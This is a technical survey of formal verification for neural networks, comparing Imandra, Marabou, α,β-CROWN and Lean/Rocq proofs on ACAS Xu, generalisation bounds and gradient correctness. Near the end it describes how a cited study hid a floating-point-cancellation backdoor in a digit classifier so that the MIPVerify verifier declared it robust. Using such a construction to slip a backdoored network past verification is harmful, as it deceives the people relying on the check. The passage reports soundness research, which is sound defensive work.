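| Approximate classification robustness | the correct class keeps a score of at least 1 | refuted, 90 s | proved, 89 s |

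Each check took a single line of code, and Imandra returned a counterexample that the user could run for every property it refuted. The times barely depend on the definition or the answer, which suggests that Imandra spent most of each run turning the network into a formula rather than searching for a solution.

These queries may also have been much smaller than they look. Desmartin and colleagues give restricting pixels to 0 and 1 as an example of a check on the inputs. They name two possible measures of distance, the number of changed entries and the Euclidean distance. Under either measure, a distance of at most 1 then allows only one changed pixel, so the region contains only the original image and 81 variants. If the timed runs used this restriction, running the network on all 82 images would have answered every query almost instantly. Their code for standard robustness also measures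 the distance between outputs by counting changed entries. If the Lipschitz version does the same, the Lipschitz property can't fail for this network, because any change to the input alters at least one pixel and a network with two outputs can change at most two of them.

On quantised ACAS Xu networks, blast did not finish.

### Matrices as functions

Part of the difficulty came from how CheckINN stored its matrices. The first version used lists of lists. A list is recursive, made up of a first element and a shorter list, so reaching the entry in row 40 and column 30 takes about 70 steps. A running program takes these steps in a tiny fraction of a second, but at each one a prover has to replace a function call with the function's definition, check whether the list might be empty, and simplify what remains. This version also checked that the matrix sizes matched before each operation, so the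 prover had to rule out an extra error case each time.

For ACAS Xu, Desmartin and colleagues stored each matrix as a function instead. The function can return the entry at a given position (i, j), the number of rows, or the number of columns. One layer's matrix, for example, has 50 rows and 51 columns, with the extra column holding the biases. Its function looks up the weights in a table that returns 0 for any position not listed.

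With this design, reading an entry no longer involves recursion, and neither do many matrix operations. The transpose of M, for example, is the function that returns M(j, i) for the position (i, j). Size errors disappear because every position outside the matrix has the value 0. The only recursion left is in the sums that make up the dot products.

The second change concerned the ReLUs. Imandra would normally replace relu(z) with its definition, and the if-then-else would then split the proof in two, just as in an SMT solver. Desmartin and colleagues switched this off and proved two lemmas instead:

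- If z ≥ 0, then relu(z) = z.
- If z ≤ 0, then relu(z) = 0.

Imandra applies one of these lemmas only when a term relu(z) appears in the goal and the sign of z is already known. If the sign is unknown, it leaves relu(z) as it is and continues the proof. Reluplex also puts off case splits for as long as possible, but like other dedicated verifiers, it has bounds that give a range for a ReLU whose input sign is unknown. The two lemmas give no such range.

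Imandra's simplifier also helps, because it stores each distinct term only once and reuses earlier results. Without this sharing, the formula for one output would refer to neurons in the first hidden layer about 16 billion (50⁶) times, because each output depends on 50 neurons, each of those depends on 50 in the layer before, and so on through six hidden layers. With sharing, each of the 300 hidden neurons needs only one term.

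Imandra still could not verify the full networks. Desmartin and colleagues therefore pruned them, removing the weights closest to zero until 10 per cent were left. This reduced the average number of incoming weights per neuron from 50 to about five. On one network that they had both pruned and quantised, Imandra's standard waterfall proved property 1 in just under 90 seconds, with no help beyond the two lemmas.

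### Real weights and the problem of termination

The waterfall, unlike blast, can handle real numbers, so Desmartin and colleagues next used pruned networks with their original real weights. This caused a type problem that has little to do with neural networks. The function that represents a matrix returns both its entries and its size, and Imandra requires everything a function returns to have the same type. Once the entries were real numbers, the number of rows had to be a real number too.

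Imandra accepts a recursive function only if it can prove that the recursion ends. Counting down from a whole number to zero always ends, but a decreasing sequence of positive real numbers, such as 1, ½, ¼, …, can continue forever. Desmartin and colleagues had to define a function that rounds a real number down to an integer, prove several lemmas about it, and use the integer to show that the recursion over rows and columns ends.

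They also tried a record that avoids the problem by holding the sizes as integers and the entries in a separate table of real numbers. Looking up an entry was still fast, but operations on whole matrices became recursive again and produced many case splits. None of the ACAS Xu tests that had finished with functions finished with records. The prover and the benchmark were the same, so this is good evidence that the representation alone can decide whether a proof succeeds. *Neural Networks in Imandra* (Desmartin, Passmore and Kommendentskaya, 2022) examines the choice of representation in its own right.

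### Reading the ACAS Xu results

The table below gives Imandra's answers for the pruned networks with real weights. The last column gives the answers Katz and colleagues report for Reluplex on the full networks.

| Property | Imandra: SAT | Imandra: UNSAT | Imandra: timeout | Average time per answer | Reluplex, full networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 669 s | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts |
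| 2 | 7 | 2 | 26 | 333 s | 35 SAT, 1 UNSAT |
| 3 | 39 | 0 | 2 | 268 s | 42 UNSAT |
| 4 | 36 | 0 | 5 | 598 s | 42 UNSAT |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98 s | UNSAT |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98 s | UNSAT |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | timeout |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | SAT |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 109 s | UNSAT |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 637 s | UNSAT |

Imandra answered 108 of 167 queries. Desmartin and colleagues describe its times on the pruned networks as orders of magnitude shorter than Marabou's on the full ones, and suggest that combining pruning with verification could be worthwhile. The comparison can't show that Imandra is faster, because removing 90 per cent of a network's weights leaves a different and much simpler function, and the whole gain could come from that. A proof about the pruned network also doesn't apply to the original, so it is useful only to someone who intends to deploy the pruned one.

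The meaning of SAT in Imandra's columns is unclear. In Reluplex's results, it means that a counterexample exists. If it means the same for Imandra, then Imandra refuted 105 properties and proved three, and pruning broke properties 3 and 4 on nearly every network, as removing so many weights could well do. But Desmartin and colleagues say that Imandra proved property 1, which would then appear as UNSAT, and their table has no UNSAT answer for that property.

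If SAT instead means that the theorem holds, the answers for properties 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 match those for the full networks, but the answer for property 10 does not. The choice of reading matters because, under the first, the experiment mainly shows that Imandra can find counterexamples in thinned networks and gives very little evidence that it can prove anything about them.

The time limit is also uncertain. Desmartin and colleagues give it as five minutes in the text but five hours in the table caption. Five minutes can't be right for the networks with real weights, since the run for property 10 took 637 seconds. The average times for the quantised networks are all under five minutes, so the shorter limit may apply to those.

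Imandra may also have been checking different properties from Reluplex. Desmartin and colleagues write that the advisory is the one with the highest score, whereas ACAS Xu issues the one with the lowest. This would affect properties 3 to 10 if their code follows that description.

Finally, their table contains copying errors in the Reluplex column. The row for property 3 repeats the results for property 2, and the row for property 4 lists 32 proofs where Katz and colleagues report 42. The original paper is therefore a better source for Reluplex's figures when comparing the two tools.

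### Attempts in other provers

*Neural Networks, Secure by Construction* (Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2020), published two years before CheckINN, explores refinement types. These are types with a logical condition attached, such as "a real number between 0 and 1" or "a list of length 5". In languages like F* and Liquid Haskell, a programmer can state robustness as the type of a function. The type checker turns the condition into a formula and sends it to an SMT solver.

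Desmartin and colleagues report that the F* version proves robustness for networks trained in Python, but no other kind of property. Unlike CheckINN's lists, the types let the type checker catch mismatched matrix sizes before the program runs, but they don't make the query easier. The SMT solver behind the type checker still receives a formula with one if-then-else per ReLU, so we should expect it to have the same difficulty as the solvers in the 2017 comparison.

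Work in Rocq has mostly addressed other questions. A library by De Maria and colleagues proves structural properties of very small networks modelled on biological neurons. Another library, MLCert, imports trained networks from Python, represents their floating-point numbers bit by bit, and proves generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data used to measure its error. According to Desmartin and colleagues, it does not prove robustness.

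*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites work by Brucker and Stell on verifying feedforward classifiers in Isabelle. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so computing its output for a single input takes roughly 13,000 multiplications and additions. If Isabelle does this through its ordinary simplifier, the kernel has to check each step of the arithmetic, which adds work to the proof.

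### Four separate costs

Provers scale poorly for several reasons, and a remedy for one doesn't remove the others.

The number of cases is the most serious problem because it can double with every undecided ReLU. It can stop a general-purpose prover even when no network is involved. CheckINN contains a lemma that compares two weighted sums, and Imandra could not prove one version of it for vectors of every length. For a fixed length, Imandra can unroll the recursion completely and leave the rest to its arithmetic procedures. With a limit of 300 seconds, this worked for vectors of at most eight entries. Even with weights restricted to zero and one, two weight vectors of length eight allow up to 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations. By comparison, a sum in an unpruned ACAS Xu layer has about 50 terms.

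A general-purpose prover could discard branches early with the same bounds that dedicated verifiers use, but someone would have to supply those bounds as lemmas or as a new tactic. Desmartin and colleagues propose such network-specific tactics as a next step for Imandra.

Recursive definitions also make the query harder for a general-purpose prover, but the user can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing another representation. Dedicated verifiers don't have this problem because they store weights in ordinary arrays and never reason about how to read them. But removing recursion is not enough. The formulas that Katz and colleagues gave to the SMT solvers contained only equations and if-then-else terms, with no recursive functions, and most of the queries still timed out.

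Exact arithmetic slows every step. Adding 3/7 and 5/11 gives 68/77, and after thousands of such operations the numerators and denominators can become very long. Katz and colleagues estimate that exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, and a large network can require millions of pivots. A tenfold slowdown matters in a search that takes weeks, but if each additional split doubles the work, three or four extra splits slow the search about as much. Exact arithmetic alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Z3 and CVC4 answered none of the queries.

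Imandra's results don't settle how much exact arithmetic slows it down. Desmartin and colleagues say that real weights did not substantially increase the running time, but for property 4 the average time per SAT answer was 89 seconds with integer weights and 598 seconds with real ones. Imandra answered more than twice as many queries with real weights, possibly under a longer time limit, so the extra time may reflect harder queries.

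Proof size matters only for provers with a kernel, and it played no part in the failures of Imandra or the SMT solvers described here. We can estimate it from Reluplex's results for property 1, with about 37,000 splits per network. Each branch ends in a contradiction that may combine all 305 of the network's equations, one for each ReLU and each output. The full proof for one network could contain about 11 million fractions, and the kernel would have to check the arithmetic for all of them.

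One way around this is to write a verification procedure inside the prover, prove it correct once, and run it, so that the kernel doesn't need a separate proof for every branch. TorchLean takes a step in this direction by running bound propagation inside Lean. In later work, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, who include some of the CheckINN researchers and members of the Marabou team, instead leave the search to Marabou and use Imandra to check the certificate it produces.

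## Which properties can a theorem prover establish that a dedicated verifier cannot?

Imandra performs much worse than a dedicated verifier on a single query, but general-purpose provers like it can also prove theorems that no query can express. Such a theorem can cover every network of a certain form, how a network learns from data, or the program that trains it. Some properties that seem to need such a theorem can be written as a query that contains two copies of the network.

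### Every network of a given form

The monotonicity theorem in CheckINN concerns a network with weights ws and biases bs, and two inputs i and i′. Desmartin and colleagues write it as

ws, bs and i are positive, and i′ ≥ i ⇒ network(ws, bs, i′) ≥ network(ws, bs, i)

where ≥ compares two vectors entry by entry. The weights and biases are variables, given as lists of any length.

Imandra's first attempt at the proof failed. It recognised that it needed induction, found six possible schemes, reduced them to two and chose induction over the list of layers, but then got stuck. The goals it left unsolved suggested two lemmas:

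- A layer with positive weights and biases turns positive inputs into positive outputs.
- In such a layer, raising the inputs never lowers an output.

These lemmas make the induction short. A network without layers returns its input, so the claim reduces to i′ ≥ i. Otherwise, the first layer's outputs for i and i′ are still positive and in the same order by the lemmas, so the induction hypothesis applies to the remaining layers. Imandra completed this proof automatically. Desmartin and colleagues note that similar proofs in Rocq needed more guidance.

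The theorem is weaker than it looks because it covers only linear functions. If weights, biases and inputs are all positive, the input of every ReLU is positive too, so every ReLU is active and the whole network is linear, which makes its monotonicity obvious. The conditions on biases and inputs are also unnecessary when the matrix sizes match. For inputs i ≤ i′, a layer's two weighted sums differ by W(i′ − i), because the bias cancels, and this difference is never negative if W has no negative entries. A version that restricts only the weights would also cover nonlinear functions, because it would allow inactive ReLUs.

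That version would be useful to an engineer who can choose how to train the network. If training keeps all weights at or above zero, a single pass over the weights establishes monotonicity, even for a network with 138 million weights. However, ReLU networks without negative weights can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as an input grows, so they can't represent a risk score that rises and then levels off.

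### The extreme-values lemma

CheckINN's second structural result came from Desmartin and colleagues' attempt to prove that their network for 9 × 9 drawings of faces classifies every smiling face as happy. They defined a smile as a left and a right diagonal joined by a horizontal line. A smile produces high values in the bottom corners of the pooling layer. The last layer multiplies the pooling values by one set of weights to get the score for "happy" and by another to get the score for "sad". To complete the proof, the researchers needed a lemma guaranteeing that "happy" gets the higher score.

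A pooling value is extreme if it lies above the midpoint between the mean and the maximum of the pooling values. The lemma states that if every value is either extreme or below the mean, and the "happy" weight exceeds the "sad" weight at every position with an extreme value, then "happy" gets the higher score.

This is false without further conditions, because the weights at the other positions can be anything. For example, in a = (4, 2), only the 4 is extreme. The "happy" weights (1, 0) and the "sad" weights (0, 3) satisfy the assumptions, but "happy" scores 4 and "sad" scores 6.

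Desmartin and colleagues therefore proved two special cases. In one, the pooling values are all 0 or 1, with at least one of each. The zeros add nothing to either score, and "happy" has the larger weight wherever there is a 1, so "happy" scores higher. Imandra found the induction automatically and proved this case for vectors of every length. But the formal version leaves out part of the lemma. Each entry is labelled "extreme" or "normal", and the theorem requires extreme entries to be 1 and normal ones to be 0. The mean and the midpoint don't appear, so a person has to check on paper that the labels match the definition.

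In the other case, the pooling values are positive and the weights are 0 or 1. At an extreme position, the "happy" weight must then be 1 and the "sad" weight 0. The worst that can happen is the reverse at all other positions. If m of the n values are extreme, "happy" scores more than m(a* + a_max)/2 and "sad" scores less than (n − m)a*, so "happy" wins whenever

m ≥ n / (1.5 + a_max/(2a*)).

If the largest value is twice the mean, for example, at least 40 per cent of the values have to be extreme.

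The argument takes a few lines on paper, but Imandra could prove this lemma only for vectors of at most 8 entries. That is too few even for the toy network, whose 2 × 2 filters and pooling blocks turn a 9 × 9 image into 16 values per filter. The two cases also exclude ordinary trained networks, so an engineer would have to round the pooling values to 0 or 1, or train the last layer with binary weights.

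Other structural theorems don't restrict the weights this way. George and colleagues prove in TorchLean that FlashAttention, a method that computes a transformer's attention layer in blocks to save memory traffic, gives the same result as the standard formula. The proof assumes exact arithmetic but nothing about what the network has learnt. They also prove that the energy of a Hopfield network, an early kind of network with feedback connections, decreases as the network runs. These theorems are useful because they concern how a network computes, whereas the extreme-values lemma is meant to predict what training will produce.

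### What a network learns from its data

No verifier query can express how well a network will do on new data, because this depends on an unknown probability distribution. In learning theory, a generalisation bound limits the difference between a model's training error and its true error. The training error L̂(h) is the average loss of the model h on the n examples in the sample, and the true error L(h) is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution.

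For a finite set H of possible models and losses between 0 and 1, the textbook bound holds for every h in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The Rocq library MLCert proves such bounds from either training or test error. In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) applied it to networks they had trained with TensorFlow on extended MNIST, a set of handwritten character images. Rocq can also turn the learning procedures they define in it into executable programs. According to Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, the parameters in Bagnall and Stewart's work must come from a finite set.

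A proof assistant can confirm that such a bound is correct even if the bound is useless. A network with 13,000 32-bit parameters, about the size of an ACAS Xu network, has 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 60,000 training examples, the formula limits the difference to about 1.55, which excludes nothing because errors lie between 0 and 1. A test set gives a much tighter bound because the network is fixed before anyone looks at the test data, so H contains a single model. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.016. Bounds from training error are attractive when data are too scarce to set some aside for testing, but this simple form works only for very small sets of models.

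Sonoda and colleagues formalised a more flexible theory in Lean. It replaces the number of models with their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models can fit random noise. For a sample x₁, …, xₙ, we assign each example a random sign σₖ, either +1 or −1, and find the model whose losses f(xₖ) correlate best with the signs:

largest value over all f of | (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n |

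The average over all 2ⁿ choices of signs is the complexity for this sample, and the average over all samples is Rₙ. If no loss exceeds b in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the difference between training error and true error is, for every model,

at most 2Rₙ + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The proof first compares the sample with a second, imaginary one. Swapping an example between the two has the same effect as flipping a sign, which gives the term 2Rₙ for the average sample. The proof then shows that replacing one example changes the largest difference by at most 2b/n. Given this limit, McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far the largest difference is likely to be from its average.

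Formalising this argument exposed a condition that textbooks often leave implicit. With uncountably many models, the largest difference may not have a well-defined probability. Sonoda and colleagues solve this by requiring that a countable subset of the models come arbitrarily close to all the others and that the losses vary continuously from model to model. Ordinary networks with real weights satisfy this requirement, since rational weights can approximate any real ones. However, the worked examples are linear predictors. To apply the theorem to neural networks, someone would also have to formalise a bound on their Rademacher complexity that is small enough to be informative.

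*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019), by Tassarotti and colleagues, also uses Lean to prove a guarantee about one of the simplest learners, which produces classifiers that compare a single number with a threshold. The guarantee, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), means that with enough examples the learner reaches any desired accuracy with any desired probability.

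All these theorems assume that examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that future inputs come from it too. Moving a camera to a new city, for example, breaks the second assumption, so the theorems no longer apply even though their proofs remain valid.

Dedicated methods have recently entered this area. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) uses reachability analysis to bound algorithmic stability, which is how much a trained model can change when its training data change slightly. Stability on one sample isn't enough to bound the error on the whole distribution, so the paper adds a new probability inequality to connect the two. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound computational methods, and the experiments go up to fine-tuning classification layers on top of large language models. The stability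 bound for a given data set is computed automatically, and only the general theorem that turns it into an error bound needs the kind of reasoning that Lean or Rocq can check.

### Whether training computes the right gradient

Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which contains the derivative of the error with respect to each weight. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output. A mistake in the backpropagation code can be hard to notice because the network may still learn, only less well. A query about the finished network would not reveal the mistake.

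George and colleagues prove in Lean that TorchLean's backpropagation is correct for every network that they can write as a graph of supported operations without cycles. Let G be the function that the graph computes and DG(x) the matrix of its partial derivatives at x. For any vector v with one entry per output,

backprop(G, x, v) = DG(x)ᵀ v.

If G has a single output and v = 1, this is the gradient.

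In the two-input network y = ReLU(z₁) + 2·ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁, both ReLUs are active at x = (0.25, 0.75). Backpropagation starts with 1 at the output and passes 1 to z₁ and 2 to z₂. Then x₁ receives 1·2 and 2·(−1), which add up to 0, and x₂ receives 1·1 and 2·1, which add up to 3. The gradient is therefore (0, 3), which is correct because y equals 3x₂ in this region. A program that overwrote the first contribution to x₁ with the second, instead of adding them, would return −2 for x₁.

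The proof in Lean first shows that the backward pass is the transpose of the corresponding forward pass, which requires only algebra. It then uses calculus to show that the forward pass is the true derivative. Both steps use one lemma per operation and combine the lemmas along the graph, so a new architecture made from existing operations needs no new proof.

The theorem has several conditions:

- It concerns exact real numbers. Rounding and the code that runs on a GPU are outside it.
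- Every operation needs a correct derivative rule. George and colleagues have proved such rules for linear and convolutional layers, softmax, several smooth activation functions and common losses, but not for pooling.
- ReLU has no derivative at 0, so its input must not be 0. In the example, the theorem does not apply where x₁ = x₂. The gradient is (2, 1) on one side of that line and (0, 3) on the other, and the program returns a value on the line by convention.
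- It covers attention and some complete transformer sublayers, but not entire GPT-style models or the masked attention they use.
- It covers first derivatives only.

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems with Formal Mathematics* (Selsam et al., 2017) presents Certigrad, an earlier Lean system for models that draw random samples during training, and proves that the gradients it samples are correct on average. Theorem provers can also establish that a training algorithm converges. In Rocq, the perceptron algorithm, which trains a single neuron, has been proved to converge whenever a linear boundary can separate the two classes.

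### Two copies of one network

The theorem about positive weights doesn't apply to the two-input network, because x₁ has the weight −1 in z₂. The network is still monotone for inputs between 0 and 1. Its gradient there is (2, 1) or (0, 3), so raising an input never lowers y. A dedicated verifier can prove that the network is monotone on this range.

Monotonicity compares two runs of the network, whereas an ordinary query describes only one. We therefore put two copies of the network into the query, with the same weights but different inputs, x and x′ = x + d. The same construction works for other comparisons if we change the allowed differences d and the bad outcome.

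| Property | Allowed differences d | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | every entry is at least 0 | N(x) exceeds N(x′) by a small margin |
| Global robustness | every entry lies between −δ and δ | some score differs by ε or more |
| Individual fairness | 0 except in a protected attribute, such as sex | the network accepts one person and rejects the other |

Monotonicity needs the margin because verifiers usually work with inequalities that allow equality, so x = x′ would otherwise count as a counterexample. Global robustness has to compare scores rather than classes because any continuous classifier that uses at least two classes has a boundary between them, and points on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together.

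Wu and colleagues describe queries with several networks as a standard use of Marabou. If a tool accepts only one network, the user can combine the two copies into a single network that takes inputs x and d, computes both copies side by side, and subtracts one output from the other in a final layer.

For our example, interval arithmetic is useless. It puts both outputs between 0 and 5 and so allows y − y′ to be as large as 5, even when the two inputs are equal. Backward substitution does better. We replace ReLU(z₂) with its upper line (z₂ + 1)/2 and ReLU(z₂′) with the lower line z₂′/2. The terms in x then cancel:

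y − y′ ≤ (z₁ − z₁′) + (z₂ − z₂′) + 1 = 1 − d₁ − 2d₂ ≤ 1

The true maximum is 0, so the verifier still has to split on z₂ and z₂′.

| z₂ | z₂′ | Upper bound on y − y′ |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −2d₁ − d₂ |
| active | active | −3d₂ |
| active | inactive | −3d₂ |
| inactive | active | −2d₁ − d₂ |

None of these bounds is positive, so the answer is UNSAT for every positive margin. In the two mixed cases, the verifier also has to use the conditions from the split. For instance, with z₂ active and z₂′ inactive, y − y′ equals 2z₂ − 2d₁ − d₂, and z₂′ ≤ 0 means z₂ is at most d₁ − d₂.

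### What the second copy costs

Doubling the network squares the number of possible cases. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLUs, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of states instead of 2³⁰⁰. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for property 1, and if a comparison squared that number, it would need more than a billion. Real queries may need far fewer, but the second copy also makes it harder to split the input region. With ten inputs instead of five, halving the range of every input produces 1,024 boxes instead of 32.

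The bounds also become looser. Most of a ReLU's contribution cancels out of the difference when it is active in both copies, but when it is undecided, each copy is bounded by its own straight line, and the gap between the lines remains even for identical inputs. In the example, one such ReLU added 1 to the bound. In a large network, hundreds of these gaps can add up.

Some of the three properties are harder to verify than others. For fairness, the two inputs differ in a single attribute, so the query has only one more input than an ordinary query. Global robustness is harder because every entry of d can vary.

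Bounding the network's derivatives can sometimes prove monotonicity with less computation and without a second copy of the network. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 when the corresponding ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. The derivative of y is 2s₁ − 2s₂ with respect to x₁ and s₁ + 2s₂ with respect to x₂. The first ReLU is always active, so s₁ = 1 and neither derivative can be negative. This proves monotonicity without any splits. In deeper networks, the ranges for the derivatives can become too wide to determine whether the network is monotone.

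A query can also contain more than two copies of the network. Wu and colleagues describe work in which Amir and colleagues used Marabou to search for infinite loops in a robot's navigation network. The query contained k copies of the network, one per time step. Its constraints passed each state to the next copy and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and some of them also occurred on the real robot. An UNSAT answer to such a query rules out loops of k steps but not longer ones.

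### Questions that copies cannot express

With k copies, a verifier can decide statements of the form "for all inputs x₁, …, xₖ, …", because a counterexample is a single list of k inputs. Statements that combine "for all" with "there exists" don't have this form. Suppose a bank wants every rejected applicant to have some small change that would lead to acceptance:

for every rejected x, there is an x′ close to x that the network accepts

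A counterexample is an applicant for whom every small change fails. To confirm one, a verifier would have to solve another verification problem about all the x′ near x. A query cannot nest one problem inside another.

The user can often get around this by proposing the changes in advance, for example "repay 1,000 euros of debt" or "wait six months". The verifier then searches for a rejected applicant whom neither change would help, using a query that contains three copies of the network. An UNSAT result proves the original statement, but a SAT result leaves it open, because some other change might have helped that applicant.

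A verifier such as Marabou cannot prove statements about all weights, because the first layer would then multiply unknown weights by unknown inputs, and the equations would no longer be linear. A tool that can bound products might still handle one architecture with a limited range for each weight. However, no finite number of such queries would cover every depth and width, or a system that runs for an unlimited number of steps, such as a controlled vehicle.

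Probabilistic properties are also difficult for a dedicated verifier. "At most 1 per cent of inputs are misclassified" can be true even when some inputs are misclassified, so finding one doesn't disprove it. The verifier would have to measure the set of all misclassified inputs, and even that would not be enough if the input distribution were unknown.

A user can state all of these properties in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, but they aren't necessarily easy to prove. For the bank's network, the user would have to find a suitable change for each region of inputs and then prove inequalities about the trained network. These inequalities are ordinary queries for a dedicated verifier, which can check them much faster.

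### Nonlinear functions and mixed constraints

Dedicated verifiers can check some properties that compare a network's inputs with its outputs, although the usual query, with separate conditions P(x) and Q(N(x)), can't express them directly. In Marabou, a linear constraint can combine any variables of the query, including inputs, outputs and hidden neurons, so a user can check whether an output ever exceeds one of the inputs. For tools that only accept separate conditions, the user can add a connection to the network that carries the input to the last layer and computes the difference there.

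Wu and colleagues list several applications of this freedom:

- Constraints on hidden neurons made it possible to prove that certain patterns of active and inactive ReLUs always lead to the same prediction.
- Linear constraints on the inputs describe changes in brightness or a uniform haze, which are more realistic than independent changes to every pixel.
- For changes that are hard to write down, such as different weather, the query includes a second network that generates the images and passes them to the classifier.
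- Rounding and clipping constraints describe quantised networks.

Functions that are not piecewise linear remain harder for dedicated verifiers, as the competition results for vision transformers show. A property that contains a product, such as a braking distance that grows with the square of the speed, is hard for the same reason. The verifier has to bound the product between simpler functions, and the bounds may be too loose to prove the property.

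General-purpose provers don't restrict what the user can write, but their automation has similar limits. Desmartin and colleagues point out that Imandra and Z3 have procedures for polynomials, which don't cover the sigmoid. In Imandra, a user can define such a function as the limit of a sequence of approximations and reason about it by induction. But CheckINN's results on trained networks are all for networks that use only linear operations, ReLU and maximum.

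### Results by property and tool

In the table, "automatic" means that the tool finds the proof once the user has stated the property and any lemmas mentioned.

| Property | Tool | Can the user state it? | Is the proof automatic? | Largest case reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | α,β-CROWN | yes | yes | image classifier with 138 million parameters |
| Reachability | Imandra | yes | yes, with two lemmas about ReLU | ACAS Xu networks with 10 per cent of their weights |
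| Global robustness | Reluplex | yes, with two copies | yes | small networks |
| Loops of k steps | Marabou | yes, with k copies | yes | robot navigation network |
| Monotonicity of all networks with positive weights and biases | Imandra | yes | yes, with two lemmas | every depth and width |
| Extreme-values lemma, binary pooling values | Imandra | yes | yes | vectors of every length |
| Extreme-values lemma, binary weights | Imandra | yes | only for a fixed length | 8 entries |
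| Generalisation from a finite set of models | Rocq (MLCert) | yes | no | networks trained on extended MNIST |
| Generalisation through Rademacher complexity | Lean | yes | no | linear predictors |
| Generalisation through stability | reachability analysis | only the stability bound | yes, for that bound | classification layers on large language models |
| Correct gradients | Lean (TorchLean) | yes | no | all acyclic graphs of supported operations |

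## How far can the answer of each kind of tool be trusted?

Researchers have repeatedly found dedicated verifiers reporting false properties as true. Some of these errors come from rounding inside the verifier, some from programming mistakes, and others from differences between the network the verifier analyses and the program that runs. A theorem prover protects well against the first two causes but hardly at all against the third.

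### A true property that fails in 32-bit arithmetic

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 1, the gap is about 10⁻⁷. Between 2²⁵ and 2²⁶ (roughly 34 and 67 million), it is 4, so the computer rounds any result in that range to the nearest multiple of 4.

Consider a network with one input x between 1 and 2, two hidden ReLUs that both receive x, and the output

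y = 1 + 2²⁵·ReLU(x) − 2²⁵·ReLU(x)

In exact arithmetic the two products cancel and y is 1 for every x, so the property y ≥ ½ holds. If a program adds the terms from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, the first addition should give 2²⁵x + 1, but the sum rounds back to 2²⁵x because 1 is less than half the distance to the next representable number. Subtracting the second product then leaves 0, so the property fails for every input. A program that adds the 1 last gets y = 1. Both orders are mathematically correct, and software libraries usually choose whichever runs faster on the hardware.

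Trained networks rarely contain weights in the tens of millions. By a standard estimate, rounding changes the sum of n terms, added in any order, by at most about n·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the network above at x = 1, this bound is 12, far more than the margin of ½. For a neuron that adds 50 products, each between −1 and 1, it is about 0.00015, although later layers can amplify the error. An ordinary network is therefore at risk from rounding mainly when a score lies very close to its threshold.

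### Rounding inside the verifier

The same kind of cancellation can mislead a verifier about a network that runs correctly. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) used it against MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes its queries to a mixed-integer solver. The paper's network has one input between 0 and 1 and a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is a very large weight. In 64-bit arithmetic, the 1 can disappear once ω exceeds 2⁵³.

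The network adds the 1 last, so it computes this neuron correctly. The solver rearranges the sums in ways the user can't control, loses the 1, and calculates that the neuron is always 0. Because the neuron determines the predicted class, MIPVerify finds only one class where the network has two. Zombori and colleagues tried 17 values of ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, each with 500 values of another weight. MIPVerify reported that the network was robust over its whole input range in all 8,500 cases, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver.

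A weight of 2⁵⁴ would be obvious to anyone who looked through the weights, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers, where only the product of the weights is large. With 50 layers, the average weight is about 2. The disguised network fooled MIPVerify in every case with ω above 2⁵⁴, and in 92 to 99 per cent of cases at 2⁵⁴. When attached to a classifier of handwritten digits, the network acts as a backdoor. A slightly brighter pixel in the top left corner changes the classifier's behaviour, and the verifier does not detect this. Very small changes to the weights stop this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

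### Programming mistakes

If a verifier answers UNSAT and nobody can find a counterexample, a false proof looks the same as a correct one. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this problem by training networks with counterexamples that only they knew. They chose random points near the edges of the boxes of permitted inputs, then trained each network to misclassify those points by a small margin and to correctly classify any other point that an attack program could find. They then attacked the finished networks with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples the attacks missed. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs.

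The table shows how many of them the verifiers "proved" not to exist. All other combinations of tool and network gave no false proofs.

| Tool | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
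| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from an error in auto_LiRPA, the library that both tools use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across the image and averages the values inside it. The library treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width, and when it didn't, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. The library's developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The two verifiers had agreed on a false answer because they shared code, so agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it seems.

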